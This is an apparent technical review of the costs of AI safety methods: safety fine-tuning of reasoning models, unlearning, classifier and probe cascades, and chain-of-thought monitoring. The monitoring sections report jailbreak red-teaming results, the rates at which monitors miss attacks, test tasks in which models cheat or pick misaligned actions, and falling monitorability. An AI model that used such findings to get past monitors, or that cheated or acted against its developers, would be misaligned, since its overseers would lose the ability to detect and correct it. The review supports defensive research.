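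### The Safety Tax experiments

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train it on problems that call for such reasoning, which can weaken its earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) tests what happens when a developer restores safety afterwards.

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, making five passes through the set. The DirectRefusal dataset gave every question the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain dataset contained long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a broader mathematics test, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

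| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on either of two safety datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain, takes almost no compute, but both make the model less accurate. DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 chips and lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain took 1.47 times as long, because its texts are longer, and lowered accuracy by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

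The competition test has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 13% means eight fewer correct answers. Accuracy also fell on the other two tests, which are larger, from 59% to 35% in science and from 92% to 49% in broader mathematics.

Results for two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models were less uniform:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Science accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
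|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, DirectRefusal | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, SafeChain | 55.6% → 54.6% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 49.5% → 34.9% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written the data, so the text resembled what the model would have produced itself. LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy after training on the same data and became no safer, so at least some of the damage must come from the training itself rather than from the model becoming safer.

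DirectRefusal also has an obvious weakness. The model makes five passes over 1,000 examples that all contain the same brief reasoning, with no ordinary problems included, so it may simply learn to stop thinking early. Huang and colleagues don't report a control run on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the 31-point loss is related to safety.

### Projecting safety updates away from capabilities

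Removing the parts of each safety update that would disturb other abilities can reduce the loss. Young's geometric theory describes this as holding capabilities fixed, and two methods implement it.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, work on each layer's table of weights, W. They run 1,000 general prompts on common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. The layer's outputs are then WK. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

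(W + Δ)K = WK,

so the layer responds to all those inputs exactly as before. Real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method treats directions with very little variation as free. It projects each safety gradient onto the free directions before updating the weights.

The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters. W-DOOR and BFPO are earlier methods of safety training.

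| Training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Mathematics accuracy (MATH) | Instruction-following (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 37.2% | 76.0% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Null-space method | 0.5% | 75.1% | 94.3% |

W-DOOR and the null-space method reached the same score on this safety test, but W-DOOR halved the model's accuracy in mathematics while the null-space method left it unchanged. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the null-space method also kept most ability scores within about a point of their starting level, although instruction-following fell by 2.9 points.

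The projection adds little compute. Each training step took 5% to 8% longer than the same reinforcement learning with no protection for the model's other abilities. The standard way to protect them is to compare the model with a frozen copy of itself during training, to stop it drifting too far. The projection replaces that comparison, which made each step about 21% faster than the standard version, and it also protected the model better.

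*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* projects gradients for the model's parameters instead of protecting the outputs of each layer. From a few hundred general examples, it calculates the directions in which a small update would most affect helpfulness and truthfulness. It then subtracts from the safety gradient g whatever part lies along those directions:

new gradient = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are the protected directions, made perpendicular to one another. The directions change as the model learns, so the program recalculates them regularly.

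In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety training raised a score for resisting harmful requests from 45 to 90 and lowered instruction-following from 64 to 57. With projection, the scores were 87 and 63. Mixing general examples into the safety data, the usual remedy, gave scores of 70 and 53. Accuracy on deliberately altered text fell from 78% to about 70% with or without projection, perhaps because neither protected direction covered that ability.

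| Training | Running time | Time factor | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 1 h 49 min | 1 | 3.97 million |
| With projection | 2 h 56 min | 1.6 | 4.39 million |
| With general data mixed in | 4 h 05 min | 2.2 | 25.21 million |

Projection added 11% to the tokens but 61% to the time. If the 61% increase applied to all the fine-tuning in a run where fine-tuning takes 0.7% of compute, total compute would rise by about 0.4%.

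### Adding examples of good behaviour before fine-tuning

Alignment pretraining starts earlier, with the text used to train the model. Researchers generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems face a tempting harmful option and choose the safe one, and mixed them into the training text at about 1% of the tokens. They then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own aims against its developers' wishes. The share of these misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions whose scenarios matched the documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

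The benefit lasted through later fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model given the same fine-tuning but none of the documents.

Training on the extra 5.5 billion tokens adds 1% to compute, and generating them may add at least as much. If a model with 32 billion parameters generated all of them, at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, that would add about another 1.5%, or more if it reasoned at length first. This estimate is rough because several models generated the documents, and the sizes of some aren't public. A developer could reuse the documents to train later models.

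Adding the new documents only at the end of training gives most of the benefit with less compute. Another version of the model added a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them from the new documents, to a finished base model, which increases training compute by about 0.2%. After fine-tuning, this version chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout.

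Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added late. The runs were too expensive to repeat, so some of that difference may be due to chance. A model whose training data had only been filtered to remove text about AI scored 48%. The safety test is also limited, because the model only has to choose the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

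### A lasting trade-off or a fault in current recipes

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for reducing the tax still left a slight loss. The projection experiments also partly support this view. When Niu and colleagues protected the model's behaviour on 2,000 general examples instead of 500, capability improved but safety got worse, because fewer directions remained free for the safety updates. Young's theory predicts the same, since each additional protected capability can only reduce the largest possible safety gain.

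Other researchers treat the loss as a fault in the data or the training method. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the reasoning model write its own safety examples, which keeps the training text close to what the model would normally produce. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this gave better safety than a common form of reinforcement learning, with similar reasoning ability and much less running time. The result also fits Huang and colleagues' explanation for the small loss in the DeepSeek model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data can give a better trade-off, which suggests that brevity alone didn't make DirectRefusal so damaging.

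In principle, the tax can be zero or, depending on its definition, negative. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training and counts it as zero if performance stays the same or rises. Under the definition in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, a rise would give a negative tax. The SafeChain team reported such rises on some reasoning tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses with a sample of the same data. The null-space method raised Qwen's score on olympiad mathematics from 37.8% to 39.0%. Gains of this size are too small to show that safety training generally improves a model.

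The evidence favors the view that most of the large losses are avoidable. Two methods that reach the same safety score can differ by 38 points in mathematics, so that level of safety doesn't require the larger loss. A small loss may still be unavoidable, particularly in abilities that nobody protected or tested. The null-space results also come from chat models with seven and eight billion parameters, which gave few harmful answers on most of the tests even before the method was applied. Applying it to Huang and colleagues' reasoning models while keeping harmful answers below 1% would show how much of the 31-point loss better training can recover.

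## Measured cost of unlearning and monitoring

Private training, adversarial training and safety fine-tuning take most of their compute before release. Unlearning and monitoring go on taking compute for as long as people use the system. Over the life of a model they add roughly

unlearning = P + kD + hI

monitoring = mI

where P is the compute for any preparation during the original training, k is the number of deletion rounds, D is the compute for each round, and I is the number of tokens the model processes in use. The extra compute per token is h for unlearning and m for monitoring.

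A model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOPs per token in training and 2N in use. If the model trains on T tokens and processes I tokens in use, monitoring that adds a fraction o to the compute for each token in use takes oI/(3T) times the training compute over the model's lifetime. For a model that trains on one trillion tokens and then processes ten trillion for its users, a monitoring overhead of 20% would equal two-thirds of the training compute, and an overhead of 1% would equal about 3%.

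### Retraining and sharding

Retraining from scratch without the deleted data takes almost as much compute as the original run. For a model with 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, each round of retraining takes 6 × 10²² FLOPs, whether it removes one record or a million.

Sharding makes each round of retraining smaller. The developer splits the data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate sub-model on each, so deleting a record affects only one sub-model. The system combines the sub-models' predictions. In SISA, the best-known version, the developer also adds each shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the sub-model after every slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before the deleted record was added. Ten shards with ten slices each would require storing 100 copies, or about two terabytes for sub-models with 10 billion parameters at two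 bytes each.

Splitting the data adds no arithmetic by itself, because ten sub-models that each train on a tenth of the tokens take the same total as one model trained on all of them. Going back over earlier slices does add some. Suppose that preparation doubles the compute of the initial training, and count one ordinary training run as 1. After k separate deletions, retraining has taken 1 + k and sharding 2 + k/S. The two are equal when

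k = S/(S − 1),

which is 1.11 for ten shards. Sharding therefore pulls ahead at the second deletion. It would still do so if retraining a shard also took twice the usual compute.

This comparison assumes that the developer retrains after every request. Most developers could batch requests instead, which helps full retraining far more than sharding. If a batch contains m records scattered at random across S shards, the average share of shards containing none of them is (1 − 1/S)^m, and sharding breaks even after 1/(1 − 1/S)^m batches. With ten shards, a batch of ten records affects 6.5 shards on average, and sharding breaks even by the third batch. A batch of 50 affects nearly all ten shards, and sharding doesn't break even until the 195th batch, after almost 10,000 requests.

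Sharding can also increase the compute needed to run the system. If each of the ten sub-models is as large as the original, every token takes ten forward passes instead of one. Each single-record deletion saves 90% of a training run, but the extra forward passes use up that saving after the system has processed 3T/S tokens, or 300 billion in this example. Smaller sub-models would avoid this problem but would be less capable, and each sub-model already learns from only a tenth of the data. Sharding would therefore look less favourable in a comparison between systems of equal capability.

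### Approximate updates

Most research on unlearning in large models is on methods that adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. These methods often also train on some of the remaining data to protect the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, changes the parameters to raise the model's error on the deleted text.

The compute needed for unlearning depends on the amount of data to forget. Ten passes over one million tokens take 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the 10-billion-parameter model, a hundred-thousandth of what retraining takes. Training on other data at the same time might multiply this several times, but unlearning would still take far less compute than retraining.

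However, it is hard to tell whether such a method has worked. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* measures what remains of the deleted data by comparing the adjusted model's predictions with those of a model retrained without that data. To make this comparison, a developer would have to do the retraining that the method is meant to avoid. The paper's algorithm therefore stops based on how far the parameters have moved and how many steps it has taken, neither of which shows whether the model has forgotten anything.

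### Correcting the output with two small models

Divergence decoding moves most of the cost from deletion to use. The developer fine-tunes two small helper models, p and q. Only p learns from the data to be forgotten. When the large model P is about to choose a token, all three models give every possible token a score, ℓ, and the system uses

ℓ = ℓ_P + α(ℓ_q − ℓ_p),

where α sets the strength of the correction. If p gives a token a probability of 40% and q gives it 5%, then at α = 1 the system cuts that token's probability to an eighth, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Where the helpers agree, the large model's choice hardly changes. Another version of the method simply suppresses the tokens on which the models differ most.

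Adding two helpers with n parameters each to a model with N parameters raises compute per token from 2N to 2(N + 2n), an overhead of 2n/N. Two helpers with one billion parameters each add 20% to the compute of a 10-billion-parameter model, but only 2.9% to that of a 70-billion-parameter model. *Divergence Decoding* compares this formula with timings for more than 1,200 combinations of models on machines with eight chips, and finds that chip time increased by close to the predicted amount. Answers usually took less than 0.1% longer, because the helpers run on other chips at the same time as the large model.

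The table below gives results on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about invented people. The large model had eight billion parameters. The privacy score penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one poor score lowers it sharply.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
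| No unlearning | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retraining without the data | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| NPO, a gentler form of ascent | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Helpers, scores adjusted by the formula | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Helpers, most divergent tokens suppressed | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Suppressing tokens got a higher combined score than retraining, but that doesn't make it a better substitute. Its privacy score is lower because it also hid information that a model never trained on the data would still have. Hiding this extra information may suit a developer who wants to block dangerous content, but it would be a fault in a bank's historical simulation, where the model should judge the chance of a crisis as people could have judged it at the time.

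Larger helpers aren't always worth the extra compute. Moving from one-billion-parameter to three-billion-parameter helpers would raise the overhead from about 25% to 75% by the formula, but the best combined score for the adjusted version rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. The helpers also need to resemble the large model. With helpers from other model families, which split text into different tokens, the combined score was between 0.44 and 0.59, below gradient ascent. Using a simple table of three-word sequences in place of the helper models adds almost no compute. It worked fairly well for blocking passages the model would have repeated word for word, but failed almost completely on TOFU.

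A developer who expects heavy use can distil the corrected system into the large model and then discard the helpers. The resulting model's combined score on TOFU was 0.73. *Divergence Decoding* calculates that distillation saves compute once the model has processed more than

e × F × (3N/(2n) + 1)

tokens, where F is the number of tokens to forget and e is the number of passes over them. For a 10-billion-parameter model, one-billion-parameter helpers, one million tokens and ten passes, that is 160 million tokens. The formula seems to leave out the forward passes of the frozen large model that serves as part of the teacher. Including them raises the figure to 210 million. A popular chatbot would process that many tokens very quickly, so keeping the helpers makes sense mainly for small jobs or as a stopgap.

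### Removing data and hiding it

Retraining removes a record completely, and so does sharding if the developer retrains every sub-model whose training data included it. A fact from the record can still remain in the model if it also appears in documents that nobody deleted.

Divergence decoding hides the data without removing them from the large model, and anyone who has that model's parameters can run it without the helpers. The developer also has to keep helper p, which was deliberately trained on the data being hidden. Someone who withdraws their personal records may reasonably object to that.

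Approximate updates change the model but often leave much of the knowledge in place. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge through carefully chosen prompts or from the model's internal activity. Other studies restored it by fine-tuning on only a few examples. The distilled version of divergence decoding did as well as a retrained model when researchers sampled many answers to the same question, but that is a weaker test than further fine-tuning.

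| Method | Preparation | Each deletion of one million tokens | Extra compute in use | Are the data gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | none | 1 | none | Yes |
| Ten full-size shards, one affected | 1 (assumed) | 0.1 | 900% | Yes |
| Approximate update, ten passes | none | 0.00001 | none | Often not |
| Two helpers | none | 0.00001 | 20% | No, only hidden |
| Two helpers, then distillation | none | 0.00002 | none | Unproven |

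The figures in this table are calculations for the 10-billion-parameter model, with one full training run counted as 1. The figures for the helpers assume ten passes through the deleted text and nine times as much retained text, the same ratio as in TOFU.

Laws on data deletion treat a record as either deleted or not, but Barez and colleagues point out that existing tests can only show that removal is more or less probable. They still consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the developer knows which records to remove. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove, because a model that has lost the instructions for making a chemical may still be able to derive them from the ordinary chemistry it retains. Even full retraining without the dangerous documents may therefore not remove the ability. Differential privacy also helps little, because its limit on how much records can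 influence the model weakens with each additional record, and such an ability may come from thousands of them.

### Classifiers, probes and cascades

The most direct way to monitor a model is to have a second model read all its inputs and outputs. If the monitored model has N parameters, a monitor with c parameters that reads every token once adds about c/N to compute. A 10-billion-parameter classifier therefore adds 10% to the compute of a 100-billion-parameter model, and a monitor as large as the model it monitors doubles the total.

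A linear probe reuses the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model already produces while processing each token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the exchange is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, FLOPs per token. A small classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

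A cascade combines a cheap check on everything with an expensive check on a few cases. If the cheap check adds c₁ to the compute of each request, the expensive one adds c₂, and the operator escalates a share f of requests, the overhead is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Suppose the first check has an overhead of 1% (c₁), the classifier has an overhead of 10% (c₂), and the first check escalates 5% of requests to the classifier. The total overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.5%, compared with 10% if every request went to the classifier. If the first check is a probe, c₁ is almost zero and the total falls to about 0.5%.

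In a cascade, the low-compute first check can flag many harmless requests, because a flagged request only goes on to a second check. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second rejects 1% of those, the system refuses one harmless request in 2,000. The first check must still catch nearly all attacks, because any it misses never reach the second check, unless the operator also checks a random sample of unflagged requests. If the first check catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%.

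*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea inside a probe, adding more complex calculations only when the simple ones leave the answer uncertain. This reaches similar accuracy to the full probe with a fraction of its compute. Since a linear probe already uses so little compute, this saves less in total than sending fewer cases to a separate model.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers screen for requests and answers that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the model's answer token by token so the system can stop the answer midway.

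The prototype used classifiers as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

The improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. In automated tests focused on chemical weapons, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on a different version from the one with the 23.7% overhead. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from the cost per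 input and output token, assuming efficient software, rather than by measuring running time or counting FLOPs.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems built on the same idea. They report each system's compute as a percentage of what the older two-classifier design uses, so the newest system's figure of 3.5 means 3.5% of that design's compute, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. The "implied overhead" column multiplies their figures by 23.7%. This conversion is rough because the older system in their comparison guarded a different model and used a smaller classifier for answers than Sharma and colleagues' system did.

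| System | Relative compute | Implied overhead | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 24% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 36% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

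The implied 0.8% is fairly close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, reports that estimate.

An answer may look harmless without its question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with one that reads both together. The new classifier was more reliable, but it at first increased compute because a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, now had to read every answer.

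Newer models and more efficient software then cut the compute for that classifier to about a third. The rest of the reduction came from running it less often. In the cascade of two classifiers, a model that used about a third as much compute processed all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. The cascade formula puts the total at 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The formula gives a relative compute of about 22 rather than 27.8. At least some of the difference must come from rounded inputs.

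The first stage used 77% of the compute, so the researchers replaced it with a probe, which escalated only about 5.5% of traffic. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe did better than the smaller classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, although it flagged more harmless science questions. Two changes to its training were important. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal, and they gave the most weight to the parts of each exchange that the probe scored as most suspicious. Without this weighting, training would have pushed the probe to treat a harmless opening as suspicious whenever something harmful came later.

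The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the final system combines their scores for escalated exchanges, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Relative compute fell about 43-fold, from 150 for the single classifier to 3.5 for this system. A factor of about 3 came from the newer classifier and software, and about 14 from escalating so few exchanges.

The evidence that compute fell is much stronger than the evidence that protection improved. The newest system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's failure rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards for testers between some of the comparisons.

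The often-quoted fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% compares systems with different constitutions and thresholds. In the four-system comparison, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less. The 0.050% figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the system scores requests without blocking them. It includes any correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals is at most one in 2,000.

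### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found similar savings for a different kind of misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier, and Google used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. The study covers users' messages but not the model's answers.

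A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. The researchers instead chose a probe that scores ten-token windows and keeps the highest score, so training it requires only short prompts.

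| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, legitimate security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe that averages the whole prompt | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

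A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high for a system with millions of users. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught. The rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, which closely resembles the misuse the probe looks for, and the researchers deliberately made these prompts unlike the training data.

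A cascade again did better than either part alone. Here the probe decides the clear cases in both directions and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report a lower overall error than with Flash alone, using about a fiftieth of the compute. They also report a good result from passing on 8% of prompts. That would use about a twelfth of the compute if those prompts were of average length, so the two figures probably describe different thresholds. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in compute.

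The overall error also depends on how the researchers weighted each type of mistake. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a legitimate security question. An operator with other priorities might escalate more prompts and accept a higher overhead.

### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Monitors for dangerous topics check what a conversation is about. As AI systems take more actions on their own, developers also want to know whether a system is doing something its operator didn't intend. Monitoring the reasoning it writes before acting can help, if that reasoning reveals enough.

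In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave models tasks with a property that a monitor should be able to detect, such as coding problems that can't be solved without cheating, and used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. They scored monitors by multiplying the share of cases with the property that the monitor caught by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only the models' actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that saw only the reasoning.

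Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, at similar capability, by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The replacement uses more inference compute and is sometimes slightly less capable, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

We can write the compute part as r × N₂/N₁, where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the large and small models and r is the number of tokens the small model writes divided by the number the large one writes. For example, a hypothetical model a quarter of the size that writes six times as many tokens would take 1.5 times the compute. The monitor would also have six times as much text to read. If it originally used 10% as much compute as the large model, it would now use 60% as much, and the total would rise from 1.1 to 2.1 times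 the large model's compute.

This kind of monitoring has no measured false-refusal rate comparable to Anthropic's. Guan and colleagues didn't set their monitors' thresholds on ordinary traffic, and several of their tests had many false alarms. They expect fewer in real use and say false alarms haven't been a big problem when they monitor OpenAI's internal coding agents, but they call that evidence anecdotal.

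The tax may also have changed since 2025. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then hadn't materially reduced monitorability, but according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card for OpenAI's newer model reports a substantial decline in monitorability. Two remedies are to let the monitor reason for longer and to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did, both of which take extra compute for every case checked. Longer monitor reasoning improved detection in the 2025 tests, especially when the monitor could read the model's reasoning.

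OpenAI now arranges its internal monitoring as a cascade too. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, with people responding at the end. For outside customers, OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for signs of misalignment, and *Exstill* notes that the company describes the compute this takes as significant. The fall to about 1% at Anthropic applies to screening conversations for a few dangerous topics. Supervising agents through long tasks probably still takes a good deal more compute, because the monitor may have to follow many steps to tell whether an action was harmful.

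## Studies that impose two or more requirements together

Almost all the figures so far come from systems that meet one requirement. To find out how requirements combine, researchers have to build a system that meets at least two, and ideally compare four cases: neither, each alone, and both. Few have done so. Most experiments pair privacy with robustness on small image classifiers, and usually record accuracy or protection instead of compute. There is a joint timing for SafeLM, a framework for language models, but the total doesn't match the times given for its parts.

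### Private adversarial training in four versions

In 2022, Hayes and colleagues compared all four cases on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The private versions had an ε of 3.8, and the adversarial versions were trained against a 40-step attack.

| Version | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Errors in 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.03% | 97 |
| Adversarial training only | 99.20% | 80 |
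| Private training only | 96.10% | 390 |
| Both | 94.43% | 557 |

Adversarial training reduced the ordinary model's errors from 97 to 80 but raised the private model's from 390 to 557. If the effects of adversarial training and privacy added, the joint model would have made 390 + 80 − 97 = 373 errors. If they multiplied, it would have made about 322. The paper gives only one figure for each version of the model, so part of the gap between these predictions and the actual 557 may be chance. It doesn't report compute.

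Hayes and colleagues also used a 100-step attack to measure how robust the models were. Adversarial training improved robustness slightly less in the private models than in the ordinary ones, and the difference was larger on small colour photographs than on digits.

Their theory covers a much simpler classifier, which separates two groups of points with a straight boundary. Let γ be the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, and let c be the distance an attacker can move each point. Adversarial training has to work with the smaller margin γ − c. After t steps with learning rate η, the main terms in the upper bound on the loss are roughly

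(log t)² / [tη(γ − c)²] + ηdσ²,

where d is the number of input features and σ² is the variance of the privacy noise. An attack half as large as the margin makes the first term four times as large. Privacy adds the term ηdσ², which doesn't shrink however long training lasts.

The two effects almost exactly add in this bound. Hayes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that privacy compounds the difficulty of robust learning when there are many input features. The bound does suggest compounding in the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. The developer can reduce ηdσ² by lowering the learning rate, but a learning rate ten times lower means about ten times as many steps. If the attack also makes the first term four times as large, training takes about 40 times as many steps. This calculation extends the theory, and it probably understates the number of steps, because a longer private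 run needs more noise for the same ε.

Hayes and colleagues found that attack size and clipping also interact through the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss changes around the best solution. For the simple classifier, the curvature is c/(2‖θ‖), where c is proportional to the attack size and ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. A larger attack raises the curvature, and so does clipping, because it keeps the parameters small. Doubling the attack size and halving the parameter length would quadruple the curvature. The researchers trained 2,500 simple digit classifiers with different attack sizes and clipping limits, then another 2,500 with different attack sizes and values of ε. Solutions with higher curvature tended to be less accurate on new digits.

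### How each requirement affects the other

Private training can weaken robustness even if the developer does no adversarial training. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) explains this with a model of a small image network. Each private training step adds random noise to the network's weights, and the noise builds up. The network multiplies an attacker's small input changes by those weights, so larger random weights make the attack more effective.

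Their upper bound on the loss under attack includes a noise term proportional to √T × σ, where T is the number of steps and σ is the noise per step. For a fixed ε, σ has to grow in proportion to √T, so the term grows in proportion to T. An upper bound can rise without the actual loss rising, so this result shows how privacy could harm robustness but doesn't prove that it must.

Xu and Chen also tested private digit classifiers at ε = 3. They added a blank border around each digit and shrank the picture back to its original size, which made the digit smaller. With the widest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on unaltered pictures and from 95% to 1% under attack. They didn't include a non-private model in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from privacy. They studied private training alone and didn't measure compute.

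Wu and colleagues measured the share of test pictures that a classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee that small changes to the picture wouldn't change the label. Private training raised this share from 83.6% to 88.3% on digits but lowered it from 9.5% to 3.3% on colour photographs. So Bu and Zhang's earlier finding that private training made some classifiers more robust doesn't seem to hold generally.

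Adversarial training can also make a model less private. Cresswell cites a test of six defences against altered inputs, all of which increased the success of membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Adversarial training can increase the influence of individual records, which makes them easier to detect.

Differential privacy limits how much each training record can influence the model, so its guarantee can survive adversarial training. The model may still lose accuracy, because clipping removes part of what it would have learned from the affected records. Cresswell's review looks specifically for harmful interactions between requirements, so it shows that they are common but not how they compare in number or size with helpful ones.

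### Fitting both into one training loop

DP-Adv, which Bu, Li and Zhao proposed in 2022, combines the two requirements in the simplest way. According to Wu and colleagues, it replaces each training example with an attacked version and then makes an ordinary private update. The attack search stays outside the private calculation, so the compute costs within a step should add, as in the earlier derivation. In membership inference tests, models trained this way were as private as those trained privately without adversarial training.

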